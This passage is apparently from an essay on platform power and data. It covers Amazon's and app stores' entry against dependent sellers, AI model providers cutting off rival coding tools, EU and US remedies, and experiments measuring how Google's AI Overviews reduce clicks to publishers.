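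Missing information also does less harm when there are more rivals. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result by Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams that, in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss from private information falls with the square of the number of traders. So ten times as many traders means roughly a hundredth of the loss. A software firm that can move its product from one model to another gets some of this benefit, but a website that depends on Google for most of its readers doesn't.

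The test also helps explain the CMA's decision not to make Google report which queries carried advertising. Those figures would help a publisher decide what to charge, so they would have changed little for one that can only stay or leave.

Passing the test does not make the effect large. The examples used convenient probabilities and assumed that the platform knows the value exactly. If nobody has measured what a source contributed to an answer, the platform earns no information rent from it. A single gardening site may also learn from the figures that it was worth 20. The larger figure for all gardening sites together is useful only to someone who can bargain for the group, like the intermediary in *Market Design for AI*. An arbiter with the power to set a fee could also use the platform's figures on behalf of a publisher that cannot make an offer. A regulator that may one day appoint an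 arbiter therefore has a reason to collect figures that publishers can't yet use.

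## Checking whether platforms use private data against dependent businesses

Platforms also learn a lot about the businesses that depend on them. A software firm that sends its customers' requests to an OpenAI model gives OpenAI a record of how fast its product is growing and when people use it. OpenAI also sells software, so it could use that record to decide what to build next, what to charge the firm, or whether to keep supplying it. For years, businesses have accused platforms of using data in these ways, but this is hard to prove because the accused company holds the evidence. Amazon, Google and Apple have faced the accusation for longer than the AI companies have, and economists have measured what happened to some of the businesses involved.

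### The products Amazon began to sell

Amazon sells goods itself and runs a marketplace for other sellers. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, worked out which of those sellers' products Amazon was likely to start selling. In June 2013 they collected details of 163,853 products, from electronics to toys, that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, about 3%. The table shows their estimates of how much each feature of a product changed the odds of Amazon's entry, with its other features held constant.

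| Feature of the product in June 2013 | Change in the odds that Amazon entered |
|---|---|
| Average customer rating above 4, compared with no rating | 25% higher |
| Twice as many sellers | 22% higher |
| Twice the price | 18% higher |
| Main seller lists twice as many products | 8% higher |
| Twice the shipping cost | 7% lower |
| Amazon's warehouses already ship it for the seller | 8% lower |
| Twice the sales-rank number, meaning lower sales | 10% lower |
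| One more answer a month from sellers to shoppers' questions | about 10% lower |

Amazon chose to sell popular, well-reviewed products that were easy to source. It tended to avoid products that sellers had to explain to shoppers. Zhu and Liu suggest that Amazon may have wanted sellers to keep explaining these products, or may not have wanted to do so itself, but they cannot tell which.

To measure the effects of Amazon's entry, the researchers paired each product it entered with a similar one it did not. Prices in the two groups were about the same, but buyers of the products Amazon entered saved an average of $1.84 on shipping. Those products also had sales-rank numbers 57% lower, meaning they sold better. By the second visit, over 40% of outside sellers in both groups had stopped offering their products, but the rate was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered. Sellers that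 had faced competition from Amazon also cut their total product listings by 24.1% compared with other sellers, and became slightly less likely to use its warehouses.

The pairs may still have differed in some way that Zhu and Liu could not observe. They calculate that, depending on the result, a hidden factor would have to shift the odds of entry by between 30% and more than 100% to explain their findings away. They consider this a demanding standard, but the lower end isn't very demanding, since a good customer rating shifts the odds by 25%.

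A bigger gap between these results and the accusation is that Zhu and Liu took every feature in the table from Amazon's public pages, so any competitor with a web scraper could have drawn up much the same list of targets. They accept that Amazon may have chosen its products by some independent process, but give two reasons for doubting it. One is that Amazon avoided products that its own warehouses already shipped, which a buying department that ignored the marketplace would have had no reason to do. But Amazon already earns fees on those products, so it may have avoided them only to protect those fees. If Amazon was choosing on the basis of private records, the products in its own warehouses should have been especially attractive, since it knew most about them. The better reason is that current and former Amazon executives interviewed by the journalist Brad Stone suggested that the company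 did learn from its marketplace.

### What Amazon's staff could see

In April 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported similar accounts from more than 20 former employees of Amazon's own-brand business, who described looking up data on outside sellers while developing products. One example was a car-boot organiser from a small company called Fortem. Amazon's rules let staff use aggregated data, which combined all sellers of a product, but Fortem made nearly all the sales of its organiser, so the total closely matched its own sales. Amazon replied that its policy barred employees from using non-public data about individual sellers to decide which own-brand products to launch, and it opened an internal investigation.

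According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022), the Commission had already opened a formal investigation in July 2019. It sent Amazon its preliminary findings in November 2020 and closed the case in December 2022 by making a set of promises from Amazon legally binding. Amazon may no longer use non-public data about its marketplace sellers to benefit its own retail business. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission* notes that this promise covers aggregate as well as individual figures, which closes the loophole in the Fortem story.

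Amazon's promises apply across the European Economic Area, except that those on the Buy Box, which holds the default purchase button, and the Prime delivery scheme don't cover Italy. The European Commission left Italy out of those parts because the Italian competition authority had imposed its own remedies in 2021. Because the case ended in promises, there was no final ruling on whether Amazon broke the law. The best-known example of a platform misusing sellers' data therefore rests on what former staff told journalists and on findings that the Commission never had to defend in court.

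### Developers who expect Google to enter

A platform can affect its developers before it launches a competing product. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android app developers who had reason to expect Google to enter their market soon. As the threat grew, these developers put less work into new features for the affected apps and raised those apps' prices, which makes sense for products that may not last long. They shifted their efforts to innovate to other apps.

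Wen and Zhu interpret this in two ways. Google may have pushed developers into less profitable areas and strengthened its own position, or it may have saved them from writing another version of an app that already had many. Which effect matters more depends on how different the abandoned versions would have been, which is hard to know because they were never written.

Other studies of app stores have found mixed effects. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Major updates became 9.6% more likely for competing photography apps than for similar apps that Google's entry did not affect. An earlier version of the study reports that developers also released more new photography apps. The most likely explanation is that Google's launch got more people interested in photography apps. *App Store Marketplace Competition*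 (2023) compares Apple's and Google's stores and finds that Apple's new apps helped outside developers, while a new Google app reduced the number of people using outside developers' apps.

Evidence from shopping is just as mixed. A study of the Chinese retailer JD.com, summarised in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that prices and revenues rose in the product groups JD.com entered. But JD.com entered only 18 of the nearly 2,300 groups during the month studied, and the study could not establish whether its entry caused the rise.

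All these studies measure what happens when a platform competes with its own customers. None of them can distinguish a platform that studied its customers' private data from one that looked at the bestseller list. The platforms may still have used private data, but banning its use might leave most of the measured effects in place.

### Apple and the counting of conversions

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which makes an app ask permission before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. This changed what app firms could find out, though Apple did not copy anyone's product. A games company that advertises on Facebook, for example, wants to know whether the person who saw the advertisement went on to install the game. Deciding which advertisement gets the credit for a sale or installation is called conversion attribution. Before the change, Facebook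 and the games company could usually match the two events through an identifying number on the iPhone.

If a user refuses tracking, the advertiser has to rely on Apple's attribution system, whose reports arrive late, give few details and don't identify users. Apple also sells ads in its App Store. It did not classify attribution for those ads as tracking, so it could tell advertisers which ads had led to installations without showing users the prompt. Apple was therefore selling ads while also measuring the results of its competitors' ads. The complaint here was about unequal treatment, though a company in that position could also miscount, as advertising platforms have done before.

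Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated in 2022 that losing data from outside Meta's services would raise the median cost of winning one extra customer through advertising on Meta, which owns Facebook, by 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. They ran experiments with more than 70,000 advertisers, comparing advertising that used the outside data with advertising that did not. They did the work with Meta, which had campaigned against Apple's change. The 37% increase would also apply only if all the data disappeared, whereas Apple's rule removes it only for iPhone users who refuse. Meta depends on Apple's phones too, and in February 2022 it told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

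Competition authorities have since ruled against the way Apple did this. France's authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It objected to a design that made outside publishers ask users for consent twice while Apple held itself to an easier standard, but not to Apple's aim of protecting privacy. It thought small publishers suffered most. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million that December, finding that Apple had imposed the terms on its partners and that the terms went further than privacy required. Apple rejected both decisions and said its rules protect users.

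A ban on using customers' data would not have prevented Apple's advantage, which came from deciding who could measure a sale.

### When a ban on copying helps invention

Even if a platform uses private data to copy its customers, a ban isn't necessarily justified. Copying lowers prices or shipping costs in some cases, and it can either encourage or discourage invention. The Paris School of Economics' *Insider imitation and innovation on platforms* (2021) describes *insider imitation* as the use of non-public data to launch a competing own-brand product. *Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2025) presents a model in which a ban can increase or reduce invention, depending on how likely a new product is to become a very big seller (in their terms, how thick the right tail of demand is).

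For example, if copying a developer's new product would cost the platform 10 and win it half of the product's profits, copying is worthwhile only if those profits are above 20.

In a market that depends on hits, one product in ten earns 100 and the rest earn 5. A platform that can see the sales data copies only the hits. The developer keeps 50 from each hit and 5 from each of the others, an average of 9.5. If the platform is banned from using the data, it can't tell which products are hits. Copying one at random would bring in 7.25 on average, less than the cost of copying, so the platform copies nothing. The developer's average rises to 14.5, which makes inventing new products much more attractive.

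Suppose instead that a market has no big hits, and half the products earn 30 while the other half earn 15. With the data, the platform copies only the better half, and the developer makes 15 on average. Without the data, copying a product at random brings in 11.25 on average, which is more than copying costs, so the platform copies everything and the developer's average falls to 11.25. The ban hurts the developer here because the platform can no longer use the data to identify products that aren't worth copying.

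Madsen and Vellodi also find that regulators can do better than a plain ban by controlling which data a platform may use and when. In the second market, suppose the platform may look at a product's sales only after a tenth of its commercial life has passed. The platform would gain 1.25 on average by copying blindly at once, but 1.75 by waiting and copying only the better products, so it waits. The developer gets a head start on its best products and makes 15.75, more than under a ban or with no rule.

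These examples assume that a platform without private data cannot tell which products are succeeding. On Amazon, sales ranks and reviews reveal this publicly, so a ban on using private data would protect successful products less than the examples suggest. With business software, outsiders can rarely see how much a company's customers use it. A ban might therefore matter more for AI models than for kitchen gadgets, provided that somebody could check whether the platform obeyed it.

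### Model providers and rival coding tools

AI coding tools are the clearest example of the conflict. A tool such as Cursor or Windsurf reads a programmer's files, sends parts of them to a model and uses the reply to change the code. Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to such tools and also sell their own. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI has Codex.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to its Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, a purchase it never completed. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Windsurf had already said it did not get direct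 access to Claude 4 on launch day, although Cursor and other competing tools seemed to have it. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude Sonnet 4 with their own access keys. The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut access for Windsurf in particular.

In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its supply of models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November, and would not provide future models. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, citing past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies and his admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI said it was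 giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

OpenAI did not mention that Cursor competes with Codex, and there is no need to assume that this was the real reason. Its stated grievance is believable. xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to help train its own, so a customer had learned too much from its supplier. Cursor also had an alternative. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI business in July and offered it on every plan. A small tool without a rich owner would have been in more trouble.

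Prices are harder to interpret than cut-offs. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cursor's price rises were sending large customers to Claude Code. Anthropic makes Claude Code and also supplies Cursor, but the customers' move does not show that Anthropic squeezed Cursor by charging it too much. Cursor may have raised prices because programmers were sending longer jobs to the models, or because its investors wanted a profit. Some firms rejected both companies' products in favor of open-source harnesses, the software that connects a model to a programmer's files and commands, and cut their bills by up to 97%. This suggests that neither company had these customers trapped.

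An outsider can test for a margin squeeze without seeing any logs by calculating what a heavy user of the provider's own tool would pay for the same number of tokens at the provider's developer rates. If the tool costs much less than that, an independent competitor paying those rates cannot match its price at a profit. The provider may still have an innocent explanation, since many subscribers use very little, but checking this requires the provider's data on subscriber usage.

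Nothing in these episodes shows that Anthropic or OpenAI studied customers' usage data to improve its own tools. The companies have publicly described the cut-offs in their own words, and the price rises and customer departures are also documented. The use of private data is a suspicion. The alternative explanation, much the same as at Amazon, is that anyone could see by early 2025 that coding tools were selling well.

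### What the providers promise

The suspicion alone has changed how some large customers behave. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses Anthropic's models only for less sensitive work and relies on its own models internally. It also reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton has barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, and that Palantir, which offers Anthropic's models to its own customers, wants an irrevocable guarantee that Anthropic will keep none of the data. The original report, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, described the mood among customers as "paranoia".

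Anthropic's customers were reacting to a June 2026 change that let the company keep usage logs from its Fable model for 30 days. Anthropic made the change to guard against complex and novel attacks. OpenAI faced claims that it might have trained models on users' data to help solve a mathematical problem. Both companies say they do not train on customers' data unless the customer opts in. They do collect anonymised usage metadata to improve their products.

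This promise is narrower than it may sound. If a customer's traffic triples after it launches a feature for accountants, the promise stops the provider from training a model on the accountants' files, but not from noticing the growth and building its own feature for accountants. Amazon's promises do cover that second kind of use, because they protect sellers' data from its retail business altogether. Anonymising the data doesn't necessarily help either. If one coding tool accounts for most of a certain kind of traffic, the total for that traffic describes the tool, as happened with Fortem's sales.

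Keeping no data, as Palantir requested, would be a stronger protection because nobody can misuse records that don't exist. But a provider that deletes everything immediately can't later check for someone using the model to attack other people's computers, and it will still need token counts for billing.

### Telling the business more does not help

A disclosure mandate gives a business information that the platform holds, so it doesn't help if the problem is that the platform knows too much. For example, even if Cursor received a perfect daily report on its own use of Claude, Anthropic would still have the same figures.

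Reversing the roles in the earlier gardening guides example shows what is at stake. Suppose software firms want access to a model that costs the provider 10 per firm to supply. Access is worth 100 to one firm in ten and 20 to the others. If the provider can't tell them apart, it earns the most by charging everyone 20, and each firm that would have paid 100 gains 80. If the provider can identify those firms from usage logs, it can charge them 100, and they lose this information rent even though no one has copied anything.

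A ban on using customers' data to set prices would help dependent businesses in some markets and shut some of them out in others. If half the firms value access at 100 and the other half at 20, a provider that can't tell them apart charges 100, and the second half go without. If the provider could use their logs to tell them apart, it could charge the second half 20 and serve everyone, though it would keep the whole gain.

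A rule-maker who hears businesses complain about a lack of information should therefore ask whether they need more information from the platform or limits on how it uses theirs. A publisher that wants click figures needs disclosure, while a coding-tool company worried about its product plans needs limits on what the provider may keep, who in the provider's company may see it and what they may do with it. The coding-tool company may also want the provider to disclose how it handles that data.

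### Banning the use of customers' data

The EU has the most general ban. Article 6(2) of its Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest platforms, forbids them to use non-public data from business users when competing with those users. The ban covers aggregate data and anything the platform can infer from the businesses' trade or from their customers' clicks and searches. A platform can break this rule without copying a product, and nobody has to prove that the business lost money. The Act separately gives businesses a right to see data about their own trade.

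Giuseppe Colangelo, a law professor, thinks the ban on this practice goes too far. The practice is nicknamed *sherlocking*, after Apple's search tool Sherlock, a new version of which did much the same as an independent developer's program. Colangelo (2024) argues that the ban treats copying a product the same as using data to guide business decisions in general. The second might help a platform compete better against other platforms, and he would judge the two separately. He finds the harm to competition questionable in both cases, and suspects that the ban comes from a prejudice against companies that run a platform and also sell on it. A related paper from the International Center for Law & Economics adds that unfair competition law already covers slavish copying.

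The evidence from Amazon and the app stores partly supports him, since entry by a platform has often helped consumers and sometimes developers. But those studies covered entry as a whole. If platforms can find popular products from public lists, they can still enter those markets under the ban, and consumers will keep most of the benefits. The ban hurts consumers only where a platform would have needed private data to find a good product. Madsen and Vellodi's second market is a more serious objection, because the platform there copies more once it loses the data.

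The bigger weakness is enforcement, because outsiders can see a new product but not what data its designers looked at. A platform can bar its retail staff from the seller database and log who gets in, and a regulator can inspect the logs. These controls work best when the data sits in a database with restricted access. They are much harder to apply to an AI company where the people who improve the model learn from everything that goes wrong with it, and where the same model runs both the customer's tool and the company's own.

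Article 6(2) may not apply to these companies. It binds only firms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for certain services. The first six gatekeepers, named in September 2023, included Google's parent company and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act lists search engines, app stores, virtual assistants and cloud computing among the services it covers, but not the sale of access to AI models. Article 6(2) also covers only the use of data "in competition with" business users, so it probably would not apply to a provider that used the logs only to decide what to charge a customer.

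### Separating the platform from the shop

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued for a more drastic answer in her 2019 article *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. She proposed barring a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it. It could run the marketplace or sell in it, but not both.

She argues that a rule against misusing data is hard to enforce. A company that hosts its competitors and sees their records still has a reason to misuse what it sees, so regulators have to police thousands of small decisions inside a company that knows its own systems far better than they do. A structural rule removes the motive, and a regulator can check it by looking at what the company owns. American law has used such rules before. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because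 a railway that owned a coal mine could deny wagons to other mines. Congress also kept banks largely out of other kinds of business.

Separation would also remove any benefits of a platform's entry. Amazon's buyers would lose the cheaper shipping that Zhu and Liu measured, unless Amazon kept offering it through its warehouse service. Someone would also have to decide which apps count as part of a phone, since buyers expect one to come with basics such as a camera app and a torch.

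Critics also deny that the platforms' dominance is as secure as Khan believes. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, disputes her earlier article on Amazon. It argues that entry costs can't be prohibitive, since traditional retailers and the website Diapers.com both entered the online market for nappies. Amazon's purchase of Diapers.com's parent company in 2010 weakens that example. The objection about dominance still applies to AI models, because there are several strong providers and a customer such as Cursor can use more than one. Khan's proposal is for platforms that businesses can't avoid, a description that fits Google's search engine better than Anthropic's models.

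If separation were applied to coding tools, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to choose between selling their own tools and selling model access to competing ones. If they gave up Claude Code and Codex, they would have no competing product to favour. A provider that sold only models would also have had less reason to worry about who owned Windsurf, although Kaplan objected to supplying OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic in models as well as tools. But if the tools were the better business, the providers might keep them and stop selling access to others. Independent tools would then have fewer suppliers because of a rule meant to protect them.

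A separation rule would therefore need to come with a duty to supply, or at least a decent notice period. European law currently offers little of either. Constantin points out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Cursor got about two and a half months' notice because its contract required it.

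## Measuring the effect of AI search on traffic without the platform's logs

Zhu and Liu could study Amazon from its public product pages. Search traffic is harder to study from outside because only Google has the full record of which results people saw and clicked. Researchers without that record have to rely on websites' own visitor counts, browsing data from people who agree to share it, or what happens to a site's traffic when it opts out of the AI features.

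### What websites can count for themselves

In November 2026 the digital publisher Ziff Davis said that its organic Google referrals, meaning visits from unpaid search results, had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). A publisher can count these visits accurately but can't easily tell why they fell, because Google changes its rankings and readers move to chatbots while AI summaries are spreading. Search Engine Journal noted in August that a site's analytics can't assign a visit to AI Overviews or AI Mode, so they don't show the cause either.

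Marketing firms have pooled records from many sites to estimate the effect of AI search on traffic, and PPC Land lists several of their results. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, analysed 300,000 search terms and estimated in April 2025 that an AI Overview reduced clicks to the top-ranking page by 34.5%. By February 2026 its estimate was 58%. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, followed 42 client organisations and found that their click-through rate on searches with AI Overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025.

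These studies compare one period with another, or searches that have a summary with searches that don't, so other factors may explain part of the fall. Seer also found a 68% fall in the click-through rate on paid advertisements, but a later experiment that tested the summaries directly found no effect on advertisements, which suggests that other factors affected Seer's data.

### Watching people search

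The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of nearly 900 US adults (Tech-Now, *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half*) instead of using websites' records. In July 2025 it reported that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Pew also found that people were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a summary, according to Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*.

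Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The objection about the queries is reasonable in principle. Someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is may get a summary, but probably wouldn't have clicked much without one. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit the shop's site, and Google has less reason to show a summary. The gap between Pew's click rates of 8% and 15% therefore mixes the effect of the summary with the difference between the two kinds of search. To separate them, a researcher needs to compare what people do on the same kinds of search with and without the summary.

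### Taking the summary away

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University used a browser extension, with no help from Google, to measure how AI Overviews affect traffic to publishers. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered them a bonus for keeping the extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026.

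Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing and rejected anyone with fewer than ten visits to Google, 25 different websites or ten active days. The researchers also excluded 43 people for problems with their data, including 19 who rated search results for Google. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 remained.

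A random draw then put each person in one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the remaining results up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so knowing what the extension was doing can have changed few people's behaviour.

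The extension recorded when Google had chosen to show an AI Overview, even if the participant never saw it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare searches for which Google had produced a summary in both groups, though only one group could read it. People made 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) per search with the summary and 0.62 without it, so the summaries cut organic clicks by 39.8%. They also raised the share of searches that ended without an organic click from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%.

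In searches where Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked about equally often. If the extension had changed behaviour in some other way, such as by slowing pages down, the groups would probably have differed on these searches too.

These are the figures in the version of June 2026, as PPC Land reports them. The April version had slightly smaller effects.

| Measure | April version | June version |
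|---|---|---|
| Searches by the two main groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches with an AI Overview | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in organic clicks due to the summary | 38% | 39.8% |
| Rise in searches without a click | 33% | 34.5% |

Movements of this size don't affect the conclusion, but they are a reason to say "about 40%" rather than lean on the decimal. (The 34.5% in the last row has nothing to do with the Ahrefs estimate, which happens to be the same number.)

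Clicks on sponsored links stayed at about 0.02 per search in both groups. If the result is right, the summaries took visits from websites without reducing clicks on Google's advertisements. But clicks on advertisements were rare, and Agarwal and Sen warn that they could have missed a small change.

Hiding summaries also made no clear difference to how often people searched, but the estimate is imprecise. People in the control group who stayed for the full two weeks made 98 searches on average, and those with hidden summaries made about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. The summaries might therefore have prompted a fair number of extra searches. Comparing each person's total clicks avoids this problem because the total includes clicks from any extra searches. On searches where a summary was available, people who saw the summaries made about 16 organic clicks over the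 two weeks, about a third fewer than the 23.5 made by people who didn't.

The loss varied with the summary's position and the type of search. Google put more than 87% of the summaries at the top of the page, and hiding those raised organic clicks by 88%. Hiding summaries lower down made no measurable difference. But Google decides where to put each summary, so searches with a summary at the top may differ from those with one lower down. Searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, showed a large effect. The samples of searches for a particular website or for something to buy were smaller, and the effects there were too small to distinguish from zero. A gardening site that explains how to treat weeds should therefore expect a bigger loss than one that sells weedkiller.

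### Whether people missed the summaries

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale. The average ratings were around 4 whether or not people had seen summaries. If summaries save people a lot of time, losing them should have lowered the ratings.

In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested that people read whatever is at the top of the page and are equally content to click links if there is no summary. He also accepted that someone could have saved a few seconds on many searches and forgotten about it by the time of the survey. The survey could detect large differences, since people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group. Timing people as they looked for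 an answer would be a better way to find small time savings.

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the control group. This evidence is weaker because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed another extension to get ordinary results back, so those who remained were no longer a random selection. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory.

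### How well Google's objections hold up

The experiment mostly resolves the complaint about skewed queries, since Google's own system chose which searches got summaries in both groups. In the April control group, a comparison like Pew's would have found 40% fewer organic clicks on searches with a summary (0.38 per search) than on searches without one (0.63). The experiment put the true effect at 38%, so the difference between the two kinds of search hardly mattered in this sample. Pew measured clicks differently, so this doesn't confirm its exact figures, but it makes them harder to dismiss.

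Google also defends AI Overviews on the quality of clicks. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that they remove "bounce clicks", visits that a reader abandons almost at once. If so, the remaining visits should be better on average than visits made without the summaries. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two in how often people went back to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't see.

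Google also cites total clicks. Reid said in 2025 that their volume was stable, and Google's announcement on 1 December 2026, quoted by Schwartz, put the clicks from its AI features at billions a week. Neither statement conflicts with the experiment. If people search 25% more than they did a year ago and make 20% fewer clicks per search, the total stays the same, but websites have still lost visits unless the summaries caused the extra searching. Google compares this year with last year, but measuring how many visits publishers lose to summaries requires comparing searches with and without them at the same time, as the experiment does.

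### Whom the experiment leaves out

Agarwal and Sen had no participants on phones or outside the United States, and people who take online studies for money may not search like everyone else. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, expects the effect to be worse on phones, which is plausible because a summary fills more of a small screen.

The sample also fell short of the roughly 1,500 people that Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned for in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. They calculated there that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the shortfall matters little for the main result but more for small categories of search.

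Two weeks may also be too short for people to learn to use summaries differently. After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups among the roughly 60% of people who kept the extension, and the results were similar. Sen thinks the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past summaries, or grow if Google moves towards AI Mode. Since the experiment ended, Google has made the links in its AI features more prominent, and nobody outside the company has run a comparable test of the new design.

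### From 3,000 clicks to 1,806

Suppose a gardening site would get 3,000 clicks a month from a set of searches if Google showed no AI Overviews on them. If Google does show them and the site suffers the average loss of 39.8%, it gets 1,806 clicks.

The site's owner sees only the 1,806 and has to divide it by 0.602 to get the original 3,000. Adding 39.8% to 1,806 instead is an easy mistake and gives about 2,525.

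The owner also has to apply the percentage to the right traffic. In the April data, people made 0.64 organic clicks per search with summaries hidden and 0.52 with them shown, a fall of about 19%. These figures cover every search, including the majority for which Google had no summary. If the 3,000 clicks came from all of the site's Google searches, an average loss would leave about 2,440.

### Why the experiment does not show the effect of opting out

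The gardening site might not get its 1,194 lost clicks back by opting out of AI features. The extension removed the whole summary from the page, whereas opting out removes only one site from the summary. As Search Engine Land pointed out, AI Overviews still appear when a website opts out. Google can still explain how to get rid of weeds using other gardening sites, and a reader satisfied with that answer has no reason to click.

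The site would also lose any visits from links inside the summary. Agarwal and Sen put such visits at about 8% of clicks in their experiment. If that share applies to the gardening site, its possible outcomes are as follows.

| Situation | Clicks on ordinary results | Clicks on links in the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google shows no summary | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Google shows a summary that links to the site | 1,662 | 144 | 1,806 |
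| The site opts out and Google still shows a summary | 1,662 | 0 | 1,662 |

The last row is a rough estimate. Some people who would have followed a link in the summary will find the site among the ordinary results, so the loss could be less than 144. Opting out could also affect ordinary results. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that the control won't affect ranking outside the AI features. Agarwal and Sen are unsure whether being left out of summaries will harm a site's ranking over the longer term.

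If every decent gardening site opted out, Google might have to drop the summary or show a poor one, and the gardening site could get much closer to 3,000. A site with unique information might achieve this alone. Most sites are replaceable, so they lose a little by leaving alone even if they would all gain by leaving together. This is why Radsch argues that publishers opting out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage.

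### One site that opted out

Cyrus Shepard, a search consultant, estimated that AI features brought his company's site 21% of its clicks. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes how he switched off AI features for the site for 28 days. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its Google search impressions. These fell to zero within an hour of the change and came back almost as quickly when he reversed it.

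Google wasn't yet reporting clicks from AI features separately, so Shepard compared the site's total clicks while it was opted out and while it was opted in. He estimated that people clicked on 0.9% of the AI impressions, compared with about 0.4% for the site as a whole, which is how he arrived at 21%. The site's ordinary results also seemed to get slightly more clicks when the summary mentioned the site, which raised the figure to 23%.

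These percentages are based on small numbers. At a rate of 0.9%, 500 to 1,000 impressions a day produce between 5 and 9 clicks, and by the same calculation the site gets 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google in total. A gap of that size over 28 days is probably not due to chance, but a ranking change or one popular article could also cause it, and Shepard had no similar site for comparison. He had also worked to get AI features to cite the site, so its share is probably above average. He warns readers not to assume that his numbers apply to them.

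Even so, his test is more relevant to a publisher's decision than the experiment, because it measures what happens to a site that opts out while the summaries remain. A publisher could improve on it by opting out in randomly chosen weeks, so that seasonal effects and ranking changes average out. Google expects to offer controls for individual pages by March 2027. A large publisher could then withdraw a random half of its guides from the summaries and compare their traffic with that of the rest. The comparison would be less reliable if Google replaced a withdrawn guide with another page from the same site.

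### What the missing evidence has cost

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. He was deciding what Google had to do after losing a case over its search monopoly, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). In passages Radsch quotes, he noted that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

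Google's secrecy only partly explains this gap. Publishers could have testified about their falling visits without Google's data, but they would have struggled to show that AI Overviews were the cause, and Google could have pointed to other changes. Agarwal and Sen began their experiment four months after the ruling.

Publishers also delayed their own tests of Google's AI opt-out because Google didn't release click figures until three months after offering it. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted digest of reporting by the trade site Digiday, quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off". Dicker feared that the figures would arrive just before Black Friday, when publishers are reluctant to experiment with their visibility, but they came a few days after it.

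### What only Google can measure

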